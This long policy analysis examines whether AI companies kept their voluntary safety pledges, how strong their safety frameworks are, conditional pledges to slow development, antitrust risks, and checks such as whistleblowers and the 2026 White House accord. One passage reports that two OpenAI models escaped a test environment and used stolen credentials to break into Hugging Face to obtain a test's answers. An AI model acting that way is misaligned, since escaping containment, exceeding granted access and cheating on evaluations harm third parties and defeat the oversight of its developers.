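Companies scored lowest on securing model weights, averaging 17 percent. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and only Anthropic disclosed a program to detect threats from its own staff. But a zero meant only that Wang and colleagues had found no adequate public evidence. Of the eight commitments, only the one on public reporting required companies to publish what they did, and a company that secures its weights well has good reason not to describe how. Some of the signers also develop few models of their own, so they had little to protect. The low average is therefore weak evidence that companies broke this commitment, though it does show how little outsiders know about their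 compliance.

Scores were generally higher for conduct that outsiders can see.

| Promise | Average score |
|---|---|
| Report what models can do | 100% |
| Report which uses are inappropriate | 94% |
| Mark AI-generated audio and images (seven companies whose models make them) | 84% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 17% |
| Share information with governments | 13% |

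The scoring method partly explains this pattern, because companies could earn points only for what they made public. They also have a commercial reason to tell customers what their models can do, with or without a pledge.

The 34 percent score for rewarding outsiders' reports, where eight companies scored zero, is more damaging than the 17 percent for protecting weights. People can't respond to a reward they have never heard of, so a company that says nothing about such a program probably doesn't have much of one.

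A point did not always mean much either. All 16 companies got the point for joining an information-sharing forum because they belonged to the same government-run consortium. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platform prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there. Wang and colleagues credited such steps because the commitments were worded too vaguely to support a stricter standard.

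The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, while those that signed in September averaged 42.5 percent. Both groups had at least 15 months to act, so two extra months can hardly explain the gap. Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises better matched what the first group was already doing, which would be a selection effect. They had no scores from before the pledge and none for companies that never signed, so the study can't show whether the pledge changed anyone's conduct.

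### Who wrote a framework after Seoul

The commitments made at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 are a better test of whether commitments cause companies to act, because they required each company to produce a document by a deadline. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists 16 companies that promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. 01.AI, Magic, Minimax and Nvidia joined later.

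Under the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (full text in AGORA, 2024), each company had to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable and explain how it would stay below them. Each promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not do so. Companies could withhold details if publishing them would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information. They could also change their approach later if they publicly explained why.

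Anyone can check whether a company has published a framework. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists 12 of the 20 signatories as having published one. Three of the 12 had one before the summit. According to a forum post from the time, *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, people saw Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as having safety plans and other companies as having none. The original 16 signatories divide as follows.

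| Record | Companies |
|---|---|
| Had a framework before signing | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI |
| Published one after signing | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, xAI |
| Published something narrower | IBM, Samsung |
| Published none | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) |

Thirteen companies signed the pledge without having a framework, and seven of them then wrote one. The timing suggests that the pledge contributed. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, Wildeford wrote from the Paris summit that Amazon, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI had all just released their frameworks. Five companies working purely for their own reasons would be unlikely to all finish just as a shared deadline arrived.

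Companies that missed the deadline did not catch up. METR counted 12 frameworks in March 2025 (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025) and the same 12 that December. Mistral and Z.ai had still not published one by June 2026. This also fits the idea that the deadline mattered, since few companies seem to have felt much pressure after it passed.

Some companies may have needed a safety framework anyway, because the European Union was drafting a code of practice that would ask large developers for similar documents. Comparing signers with non-signers doesn't help much. Alibaba and DeepSeek never signed and have no framework, but neither do the three Chinese companies that signed, 01.AI, Minimax and Zhipu. A company's home country may therefore have mattered more than its signature. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues,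 2025) describes a separate Chinese pledge of December 2024, in which 17 companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, promised to assess their models' safety before release. Chinese regulations already required such assessments for many public services, though mainly to control content and ordinary security problems rather than to prevent catastrophes.

The companies had promised to do more than publish a framework. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported just after the deadline that ten of the original 16 had not publicly fulfilled every part of the pledge. It gave Anthropic the highest grade, a B−, and failed six companies.

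### What the frameworks contain

All 12 frameworks describe safeguards for models in use, and 11 describe how the company will protect model weights. The parts that would restrain a company most are less common. According to METR, nine frameworks set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, nine give conditions for halting a model's release, and eight give conditions for halting its development. Only six companies, fewer than a third of those that signed, have frameworks with all three: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

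METR recorded whether each element was present, but not how strong it was. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the same 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave higher scores for saying what a company "will" do than for saying what it "may consider". Anthropic scored 34 percent and OpenAI 33 percent, while Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A framework that combined the best parts of all 12 would have scored 54 percent, so most companies could score much higher by copying from each other's frameworks.

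Stelling and colleagues deliberately set an ambitious standard that such a young field could hardly have met. They worked at SaferAI, a nonprofit that helped write G42's framework, which came third with 24 percent. They disclose this and publish the reasoning behind every score, so readers can check whether they were too generous.

The three companies that had frameworks before Seoul scored 34, 33 and 20 percent. The seven that wrote theirs afterward scored between 8 and 24 percent, with a median of 18. The pledge may have led these seven companies to write frameworks, but most of the frameworks were weak. Anthropic and OpenAI had more time to revise theirs, which may account for part of the gap. But a company can honor its signature without changing much by writing a loosely worded document, and Downs and colleagues would call a pledge that allows this shallow.

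Vague wording also makes a breach harder to prove. Stelling and colleagues found that all 12 companies did poorly at defining how much risk they would accept, often using words such as "severe" without explaining how to measure severity. A company that promises to keep risk "acceptable" and decides for itself what that means can hardly break its promise. Most companies also left it unclear who could veto a release, and seven scored zero for involving internal auditors.

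A high score doesn't show that a company follows its framework, and a company with a low score may take more care than it says. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) notes that it is often unclear whether companies follow their frameworks. By then, only Anthropic and G42 had promised to commission outside reviews of their compliance.

### Disputes over particular promises

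Critics have tried to answer this question by checking one promise at a time. A year after the first White House commitments, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported several complaints from Zach Stein-Perlman, the researcher behind AI Lab Watch. One was that OpenAI's bug bounty, which paid people for finding security flaws, excluded problems with the models themselves. The programs at Google, Microsoft and Meta left out important safety problems, such as tricking a model into helping with misuse.

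Companies had promised to reward people who reported weaknesses "such as unsafe behaviors", or to include AI systems in their existing bounty programs. Stein-Perlman conceded that a bounty program that excluded many model problems arguably met this wording. The programs may have improved since then. By 2026, Meta's bounties covered some catastrophic risks, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI.

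Stein-Perlman also said that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, one of the dangers listed in the commitments. A Meta spokesperson replied that the company did not test for this specifically but did test whether models could carry out cyberattacks on their own, which could be considered a precursor. The commitments call for attention to self-replication only "where relevant to the model's capabilities", so Meta could argue that a model unable to break into other computers was unlikely to spread to them, but outsiders would have to trust Meta's tests.

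In another case, insiders supplied the evidence. The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its safety tests of GPT-4o into one week, and a whistleblower said that staff had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI told the newspaper that it had not cut corners, though the launch had been stressful for its teams. The company had promised the White House that it would test its models, but it had not committed to a minimum testing time, so a rushed test isn't clearly a breach. Without the whistleblower, outsiders would have known only that OpenAI had done some testing.

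The case against xAI is clearer because the missing document should have been public. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI's framework committed it to sharing the results of its safety tests, yet the company released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the report in which developers usually publish them. It published one in August. xAI's draft framework had also set specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and Grok 4 exceeded them in tests of its hacking ability. The final framework, which came out a month after the model, no longer contained those thresholds. xAI was free to revise a draft, but under the Seoul commitments it owed the public a reason for any change of approach.

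It is harder for outsiders to dispute whether companies have kept promises to share information privately. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI agreed in 2025 through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, to tell each other about threats, security flaws and worrying capabilities. In February 2026 the Forum announced that members had done so, but it did not say which companies had shared information or what kinds of incidents were involved. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that no written policy required it to report serious incidents to any outside body.

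### The July 2026 grades

The most recent broad assessment is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. It assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, such as testing for dangers, safety frameworks and protection for whistleblowers. The institute's staff gathered public evidence up to June 3 and sent each company a 35-question survey, which Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered.

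Seven outside experts then graded each company from A to F in the areas they knew best, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged their grades within each area, then averaged the areas to get an overall score, with an A worth 4 and an F worth 0. The table shows the scores from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December, and each company's record on the Seoul pledge.

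| Company | July 2026 | December 2025 | Seoul pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ (2.67) | Signed, published a framework |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ (2.31) | Signed, published a framework |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C (2.08) | Signed, published a framework |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D (1.10) | Signed, published a framework |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | D (1.12) | Signed, no framework |
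| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | D− (0.98) | Did not sign |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D (1.17) | Signed, published a framework |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D (1.02) | Did not sign |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | Not graded | Signed, no framework |

OpenAI's letter grade fell, although its score barely changed. The scores of xAI and DeepSeek each fell by about half a point, which is harder to dismiss. But the two sets of scores aren't strictly comparable, because the institute had added indicators on military work and major safety incidents, and one reviewer was new.

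No company scored above a D+ in the weakest area, preparing for AI that might escape human control. The reviewers also criticized Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening earlier promises to pause. But most of the indicators measure how safely the reviewers think a company behaves, not whether it has kept its promises. DeepSeek never signed the Seoul pledge, so its F is not evidence about whether companies kept that pledge. Mistral did break a promise by not publishing a framework, but that accounts for only a small part of its grade.

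The index has the same limitation as the study of the White House commitments. The institute says it must assume companies' official reports are truthful. It did not try to judge how much companies invest in protecting model weights, because they rarely disclose this. The index relies on Anthropic's own survey answer when it credits the company with putting most of its framework into practice.

Critics have also objected to the panel. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic risks from AI and that several reviewers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, share its concerns. The indicators include whether companies endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence and whether they answered the institute's own survey. A panel less worried about catastrophe would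 probably have given higher grades, but the underlying facts, such as which companies had published a framework, would have been the same. The institute publishes its evidence so that others can reach different grades, but it keeps the individual reviewers' grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the experts disagreed.

Mistral told Axios that the method penalizes companies that release their models' weights for anyone to download. It argued that its customers decide how to use the models and can add whatever safety controls they need. That may be a fair objection to indicators that reward control over how people use a model. But it doesn't explain why Mistral hasn't published the framework it promised in Seoul, since Meta published one in 2025 while also releasing weights.

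How a company ranks depends heavily on what the graders count. Stelling and colleagues, who graded only the companies' safety frameworks, gave Meta 21 percent and Google DeepMind 20 percent. AI Lab Watch, which also considered other safety practices, gave Meta 5 percent and Google DeepMind 20 percent.

The institute hopes that its index will create "reputational pressure" on companies to do better. Its chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that the survey was already affecting discussions inside companies. More than half had answered, when at first almost none were interested, and he took this as a sign that they care. But xAI, which had answered the previous survey, ignored this one.

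## Can AI companies promise to slow down if their rivals do?

In Seoul, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below their own thresholds. The promise did not depend on what competitors did, so a company that reached its threshold first would have had to stop while the others carried on.

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticized all four companies for weakening earlier promises to pause, calling the changes "moving the goalposts". According to Axios, they thought this had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. The charge is fairer to some revisions than to others. A company that finds it has been measuring the wrong thing ought to change its threshold. But a threshold hardly constrains a company until one of its models gets close to it, so a company that loosens the threshold at that point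 withdraws its promise just when the promise would have begun to matter.

### Thresholds put to the test

OpenAI's first framework, published in December 2023, barred further development of a model whose risk was still rated "critical" after protections. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, similarly writes that OpenAI pledged to pause development at the critical level until it could build better controls.

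In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment, reached the internet and used stolen credentials to enter the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test OpenAI was giving them. Several outside experts thought the episode might have crossed the critical threshold. OpenAI did not confirm this, but said it had deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model involved.

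On August 7, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* that OpenAI "cannot rule out" critical hacking abilities in its next model, Astra, and was pausing some work. On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited both the breach and the early evidence about Astra. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*, for two weeks the company halted reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model improves by trial and error, on its latest models for customers. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while smaller ones continued.

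This is fairly good evidence that a pause threshold affected a frontier developer's behavior, because OpenAI acted before it was sure that Astra had reached the threshold. But the breach alone might have led OpenAI to pause training. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the breach had forced the pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. OpenAI also did not stop all development, though its pledge arguably didn't require that while the rating was uncertain.

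Anthropic's framework has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarizes the July 2026 version. Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress in capabilities at twice the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and if automation plausibly explains the increase. In early November, the company said in a filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold.

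Cotra thinks Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but did not take part in the study she relied on, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that the plausible range ran from 1.3 to 3 times. The threshold lies well inside that range, so the estimate would not have ruled out Anthropic saying either that it had crossed the threshold or that it hadn't.

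### "If others also did so"

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published on June 4, 2026, argues against stopping alone. One company could pause immediately, but this would mainly change who was in the lead. If the least cautious developers caught up in the meantime, everyone could end up less safe.

Anthropic made a conditional pledge, writing that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if its leading competitors verifiably did the same. The pledge also depends on systems for checking such a slowdown, which do not exist yet.

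A promise like this protects the company making it from being the only one to stop. It also gives rivals a reason to slow down, since Anthropic would then slow down too. But the wording is softer than that of the Seoul promise. Anthropic says only what it expects to do, and it names no competitor, date or amount of slowing. It acknowledges that a credible pause would need rules for what starts it, what ends it and who settles disputes.

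Conditional pledges can also stall if every company waits for proof that the others have slowed, because then they can all keep their word without slowing down. Such pledges worked well in Han and colleagues' race model, but in that model both developers pledged before the race began and every breach was detected. Real companies could agree on a common starting date, although that raises legal problems. Or one company could take a small first step and invite the others to match it, as President Bush did with short-range nuclear weapons in 1991.

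The condition that rivals also slow down becomes harder to meet as the group grows. Anthropic thinks a meaningful pause would need several well-funded developers in several countries to take part. If three developers each had an independent 90 percent chance of complying, the chance that all three complied would be 73 percent. With six developers, it would be 53 percent.

### What counts as slowing down

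Companies would also have to agree on what to slow. A delay in one training run is easy to define, but a company can delay its largest run and continue with smaller ones, as OpenAI did in August. A limit on the overall speed of progress would be harder to get around but harder to measure. For example, estimates of how much AI has accelerated work at Anthropic differ widely.

| Measure | Increase |
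|---|---|
| Code each engineer adds per day, spring 2026 compared with 2024 | 8 times |
| Research staff's own estimates of their output with AI compared with none, March 2026 | 4 times |
| Speed at which capabilities advance, October 2026 compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | 2 times |

The first two figures come from Anthropic, which warns that the first almost certainly overstates the productivity gain and the second is probably somewhat high. The third comes from METR. The figures don't contradict each other, because they measure different things. But if companies had agreed to slow down once AI tripled their speed, Anthropic would have passed that point by the first two measures and not by the third.

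OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) tracks, among other things, how much the company's staff use AI agents, what the agents cost compared with human labor, and how many experiments the company runs. According to Euronews' *Who decides when AI should slow down?* (December 8, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI are now sharing data on how fast their models are improving. They still disagree about how to measure this and when to slow down.

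Shared data could make a conditional pledge more workable by giving each company some basis for judging whether the other had slowed. But if each supplies its own figures, each must still trust the other to report honestly. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* describes a plan that would have let each company test the other's models for itself.

Detailed evidence of a slowdown may also help competitors. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative because, it said, the information could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which of them depended on the removed evidence, but readers at rival companies could not check the reasoning. Coe and Vaynman found the same difficulty in arms control, where inspectors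 thorough enough to detect cheating may learn too much.

### Requests and commitments

The calls to slow down in 2026 often sounded alike, but few of them committed anyone to anything.

| Date | Statement | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| June 4 | Anthropic's paper on self-improving AI | Conditional: Anthropic expects to slow down if rivals verifiably do |
| July 28 | *Pacing the Frontier* | None; a request to the US government |
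| September 12 | First step of Amodei's plan | Anthropic will admit embedded evaluators |
| September 12 | Second and third steps | None; proposals for companies and governments |
| September 12 | Replies by Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis | None; endorsements |
| Mid-September | Altman's replies | OpenAI will admit embedded evaluators |
| November 30 | Amodei's second essay | Anthropic will delay a training run and wait 14 days before using new models in research |
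| November 30 | OpenAI's proposed limits | None; a proposal for all developers |

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked Washington to support an international effort to build tools for slowing AI development. They did not ask any company to slow down at the time, and some weren't sure that anyone should. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes comments they published with their signatures. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing could do more harm than good but preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take. A competitor could therefore learn little from a signature about whether the signer's company would ever slow down.

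*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed three steps. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators continuing access, which Anthropic committed to do whatever others did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe and to let outsiders confirm it, but he did not propose that they stop training.

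*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes the response that day. Musk, who heads SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and had not joined earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote within about an hour that "Dario is right". Altman agreed that companies needed to pace frontier development. Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, thought the direction was correct but the details needed work. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know they had only been seeking favorable regulation or trying to influence the election.

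OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's second essay, calls for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI wants developers to agree on these limits, with safeguards required before each increase. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, notes that the limits would be "evolving" and takes this to mean that there are none. That reading is harsh, since a limit that rises only after a company has proved its safeguards could still delay that company. But OpenAI did not promise to observe any limit if other developers refused.

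### Did anyone slow down?

Altman's promise on evaluators is the clearest sign that one company's pledge influenced another's. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that he called Amodei's proposal a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. But OpenAI had already been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, so they may have discussed evaluators before Amodei's essay appeared. Altman's promise also doesn't show that OpenAI has changed its conduct.

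The evidence on training runs is weaker. OpenAI's August pauses can't have been a response to the September essay. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) attributes them to the model's escape from its test environment. The pauses did follow Anthropic's conditional pledge of June, but OpenAI gave other reasons.

Anthropic delayed its next pretraining run from November to January after OpenAI's pauses, but nobody had verified that rivals had slowed, so the delay did not fulfill the June pledge either. Anthropic acted alone, although it had written in June that a unilateral pause would accomplish much less than a joint one. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company would extend the delay if necessary. No public evidence shows that either company trained less because of the other's promise.

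Research at Anthropic was moving quickly when Amodei called for a slower pace. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported in November, based on METR's assessment, that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Most of that year came before the September essay, so the figure doesn't show that the essay failed. But the six-week delay is small compared with that speedup. Even if it stopped all progress, a company working at double speed would still make 92 weeks' worth of its earlier progress in a year that included the delay.

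Release delays are hard to interpret because the US government was also restricting releases. Over the summer, Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Amodei has listed paused launches among Anthropic's voluntary safety practices, but outsiders can't tell from a late launch alone whether a company was keeping a promise, obeying an official or fixing a fault.

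No one can show that promises to slow down have affected investment in computing. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin cites a projection that AI capital spending could reach 2.5 percent of US economic output in 2027. A developer can also delay a training run without buying fewer chips, since it has other uses for them.

Both companies say they have moved resources into safety. Heath reports this about OpenAI in August, before the September essay. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post reads Amodei's second essay as saying that Anthropic has moved a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work. Without staff numbers from before and after, outsiders can't tell how large either shift was, or whether one company's shift influenced the other's.

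Altman said in an interview on September 11 that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Amodei's essay came out the next day, so the essay itself can't have prompted the decision. Anthropic went ahead with its listing in November. If Altman hoped his restraint would encourage a rival to wait, it did not work, though nothing suggests he had asked Anthropic to wait.

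Investors and customers seemed to take the September statements seriously. AI stocks fell the following week, and Hornstein, in *Anthropic, OpenAI 'Pacing' Spooks Some Startup Customers*, found that some startups that rely on the companies' models were worried. These reactions suggest that the statements changed some people's expectations, but these people were not the rivals whose restraint Amodei wanted. Investors may also have been reacting to the warnings about danger or the prospect of new laws.

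### Could a joint slowdown be illegal?

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, an American antitrust law, bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. A company may decide on its own to improve its products more slowly, but rivals that decide this together risk breaking the law. A conditional pledge is hard to classify because "I will if you will" is both one company's statement and an offer to its rivals.

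Amodei and Altman took different views of this risk. In his September essay, Amodei called some useful forms of coordination "legally challenging" and said they would need government support. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that he wanted a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or a law. The next day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, confirmed that the company was already working with its competitors. *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Lehane compared this to aviation, where rivals have cooperated on safety for decades.

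The two men may have been thinking of different conduct. Airlines can share what they learn from a crash without agreeing to fly less. Similarly, AI companies that warn each other about a dangerous capability face much less legal risk than those that agree on how fast to develop new models.

On September 18, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California, alleging that the companies illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) identifies paying subscribers as the possible victims. The plaintiffs want triple damages and a court order against the alleged agreement.

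The plaintiffs' complaint relies on press reports and executives' public statements, as they have no leaked emails or secret witnesses. They treat Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's refusal to wait for one as evidence of intent. They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake.

Whatever the court decides, the lawsuit gives companies a reason to hide any influence they have on each other. An internal memo showing that OpenAI cut back its training because Anthropic promised to do the same would be excellent evidence that such promises work, but it would also help the plaintiffs. Amodei may have called Anthropic's November measures voluntary and unilateral partly because of this risk, though the description may simply be accurate.

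Congress might offer AI companies limited protection from antitrust law. Kitson describes a proposal by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff, reportedly included in a defense bill, that would exempt companies when they share data on biological threats, cyberattacks and Chinese espionage. The exemption would not cover the data on model progress that Anthropic and OpenAI are sharing, let alone an agreement to slow down.

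### Competitors who keep going

American companies could slow down lawfully and still lose ground to developers in other countries. Sacks and others in Silicon Valley argued in September that a slowdown would let less scrupulous adversaries catch up, and Berkowitz saw no similar change in attitude in China.

Amodei accepts part of this objection. He wrote in September that companies in democracies can safely slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian countries. In the passage that StanislavKrym reposted, he says American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Chinese developers kept up their speed, a six-week delay by the leading company would use up 12 to 23 percent of a lead of that size. But developers that mostly copy the leaders might slow down too, because they would have less to copy during the pause. Those with their own methods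 would be unaffected.

In his second essay, Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with him that the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

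Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, instead concludes from the size of the lead that an agreement with China is probably necessary. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead would allow. He would pause AI research as soon as possible as a way to start negotiations, gain time and show China that the United States was serious. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing to it. Anthropic's June pledge, by contrast, would let the company continue until others had stopped.

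A conditional pledge can answer the objection about China by requiring Chinese developers to slow down too. Anthropic's call for a pause across several countries suggests this approach. But a single Chinese developer that refused could release every American company from its promise. If the condition covered only American companies, they could meet it more easily, but by Amodei's reasoning their slowdown could last no longer than their lead over China.

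## What can hold a company to a promise outsiders cannot check?

When a company breaks a promise, someone inside it usually knows. Amodei could not secretly start a pretraining run by himself, because engineers would have to schedule the chips and watch the run for weeks. Those engineers might object or talk to a journalist. A company can also hire auditors or let in outside evaluators, and some laws penalize companies that break their public commitments. All of these checks applied to at least some frontier developers by December 2026, though several were only months old.

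### Employees who object, leak or leave

Nolan (2026) writes in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that Anthropic was founded on the premise that safety should come before speed, and that some former workers think competition has strained this mission. People who joined because of that premise have a personal stake in whether the company keeps its promises.

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of pretraining research there and at OpenAI, and wrote on X that "neither company is acting responsibly". Several colleagues who were staying publicly supported him, including Evan Hubinger, a safety lead. Amodei published his call for a slower pace the same week, but he had probably been working on such a detailed plan for some time, so the timing is weak evidence that Coxon influenced it. In the passages Nolan quotes, Coxon accuses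 both companies of recklessness, not of breaking a particular promise. But a pretraining researcher is the sort of employee who would notice if a training run started early.

By early October David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed. Robinson's departure matters to outside graders, such as Wang and colleagues, because they rely heavily on what companies publish about themselves, though a broken culture doesn't imply that the reports were false.

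A company can also ignore its employees' objections. The New York Times reported that OpenAI had disregarded staff concerns about cybersecurity months before its models broke into Hugging Face. Duball writes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the newspaper had seen company emails in which executives called for faster testing. The public learned of the staff's warnings only after the breach.

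Whether a secret gets out depends on how many people know it and what they care about. Suppose 50 employees know that their company has broken a promise. Ten care strongly about safety, and each has an 8 percent chance of telling an outsider within a year. The other 40 each have a 0.5 percent chance. If they decide independently, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will talk. If the ten have resigned, the chance falls to 18 percent. Fear of punishment can greatly lower these figures, as it presumably did in the Soviet germ weapons program, which employed tens of thousands of people before a defector revealed its scale.

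The example shows one cost of safety-minded staff leaving the frontier companies, as Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged them to do in an essay of October 8. Those who stay can object to a bad decision and notice a broken promise. But they also help to build more capable models, and managers have less reason to listen to staff they are sure will never leave. The effect of staying or leaving depends largely on how easily the company can replace them. Leaving can also add a competitor to the race, as it did when Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021.

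Companies can make it expensive for employees to speak out. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticize it, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. It dropped the terms after the news site Vox reported on them.

Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, and breaking a voluntary promise is often legal. California's SB 53 partly fills this gap. Since January 2026, it has banned frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law, which can include a large developer's failure to follow its own safety framework. But it covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so it might not cover a pretraining researcher like Coxon. It protects reports to managers, the state attorney general and federal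 authorities, but not posts on X, so competitors might never hear of a breach reported through the protected channels.

### The White House accord

Companies can also assign people to check on them. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) agreed to do this on September 29, 2026, when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

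- Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and should keep it from entering other people's computer systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and ensures that problems get fixed.

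The voluntary accord on AI standards imposes no new legal requirements, and the White House announced no means of enforcing it. Trump said the companies were "really going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). But the accord gives them little means of doing so, because each company's auditors report to its own directors and not to its competitors.

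The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, so an auditor may judge a company by rules that the company helped write. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors. Her firm sells this kind of assurance and could gain from stricter rules about who may provide it, but her question is fair because an auditor who hopes to be hired again has a reason to be lenient.

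Directors may also be unable to control a company even with the legal power to do so. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he returned within five days. Most of the directors who had dismissed him then left the board. The board had not accused him of breaking a safety promise, but the episode shows that employees, who can restrain a company themselves, can also stop its directors from doing so.

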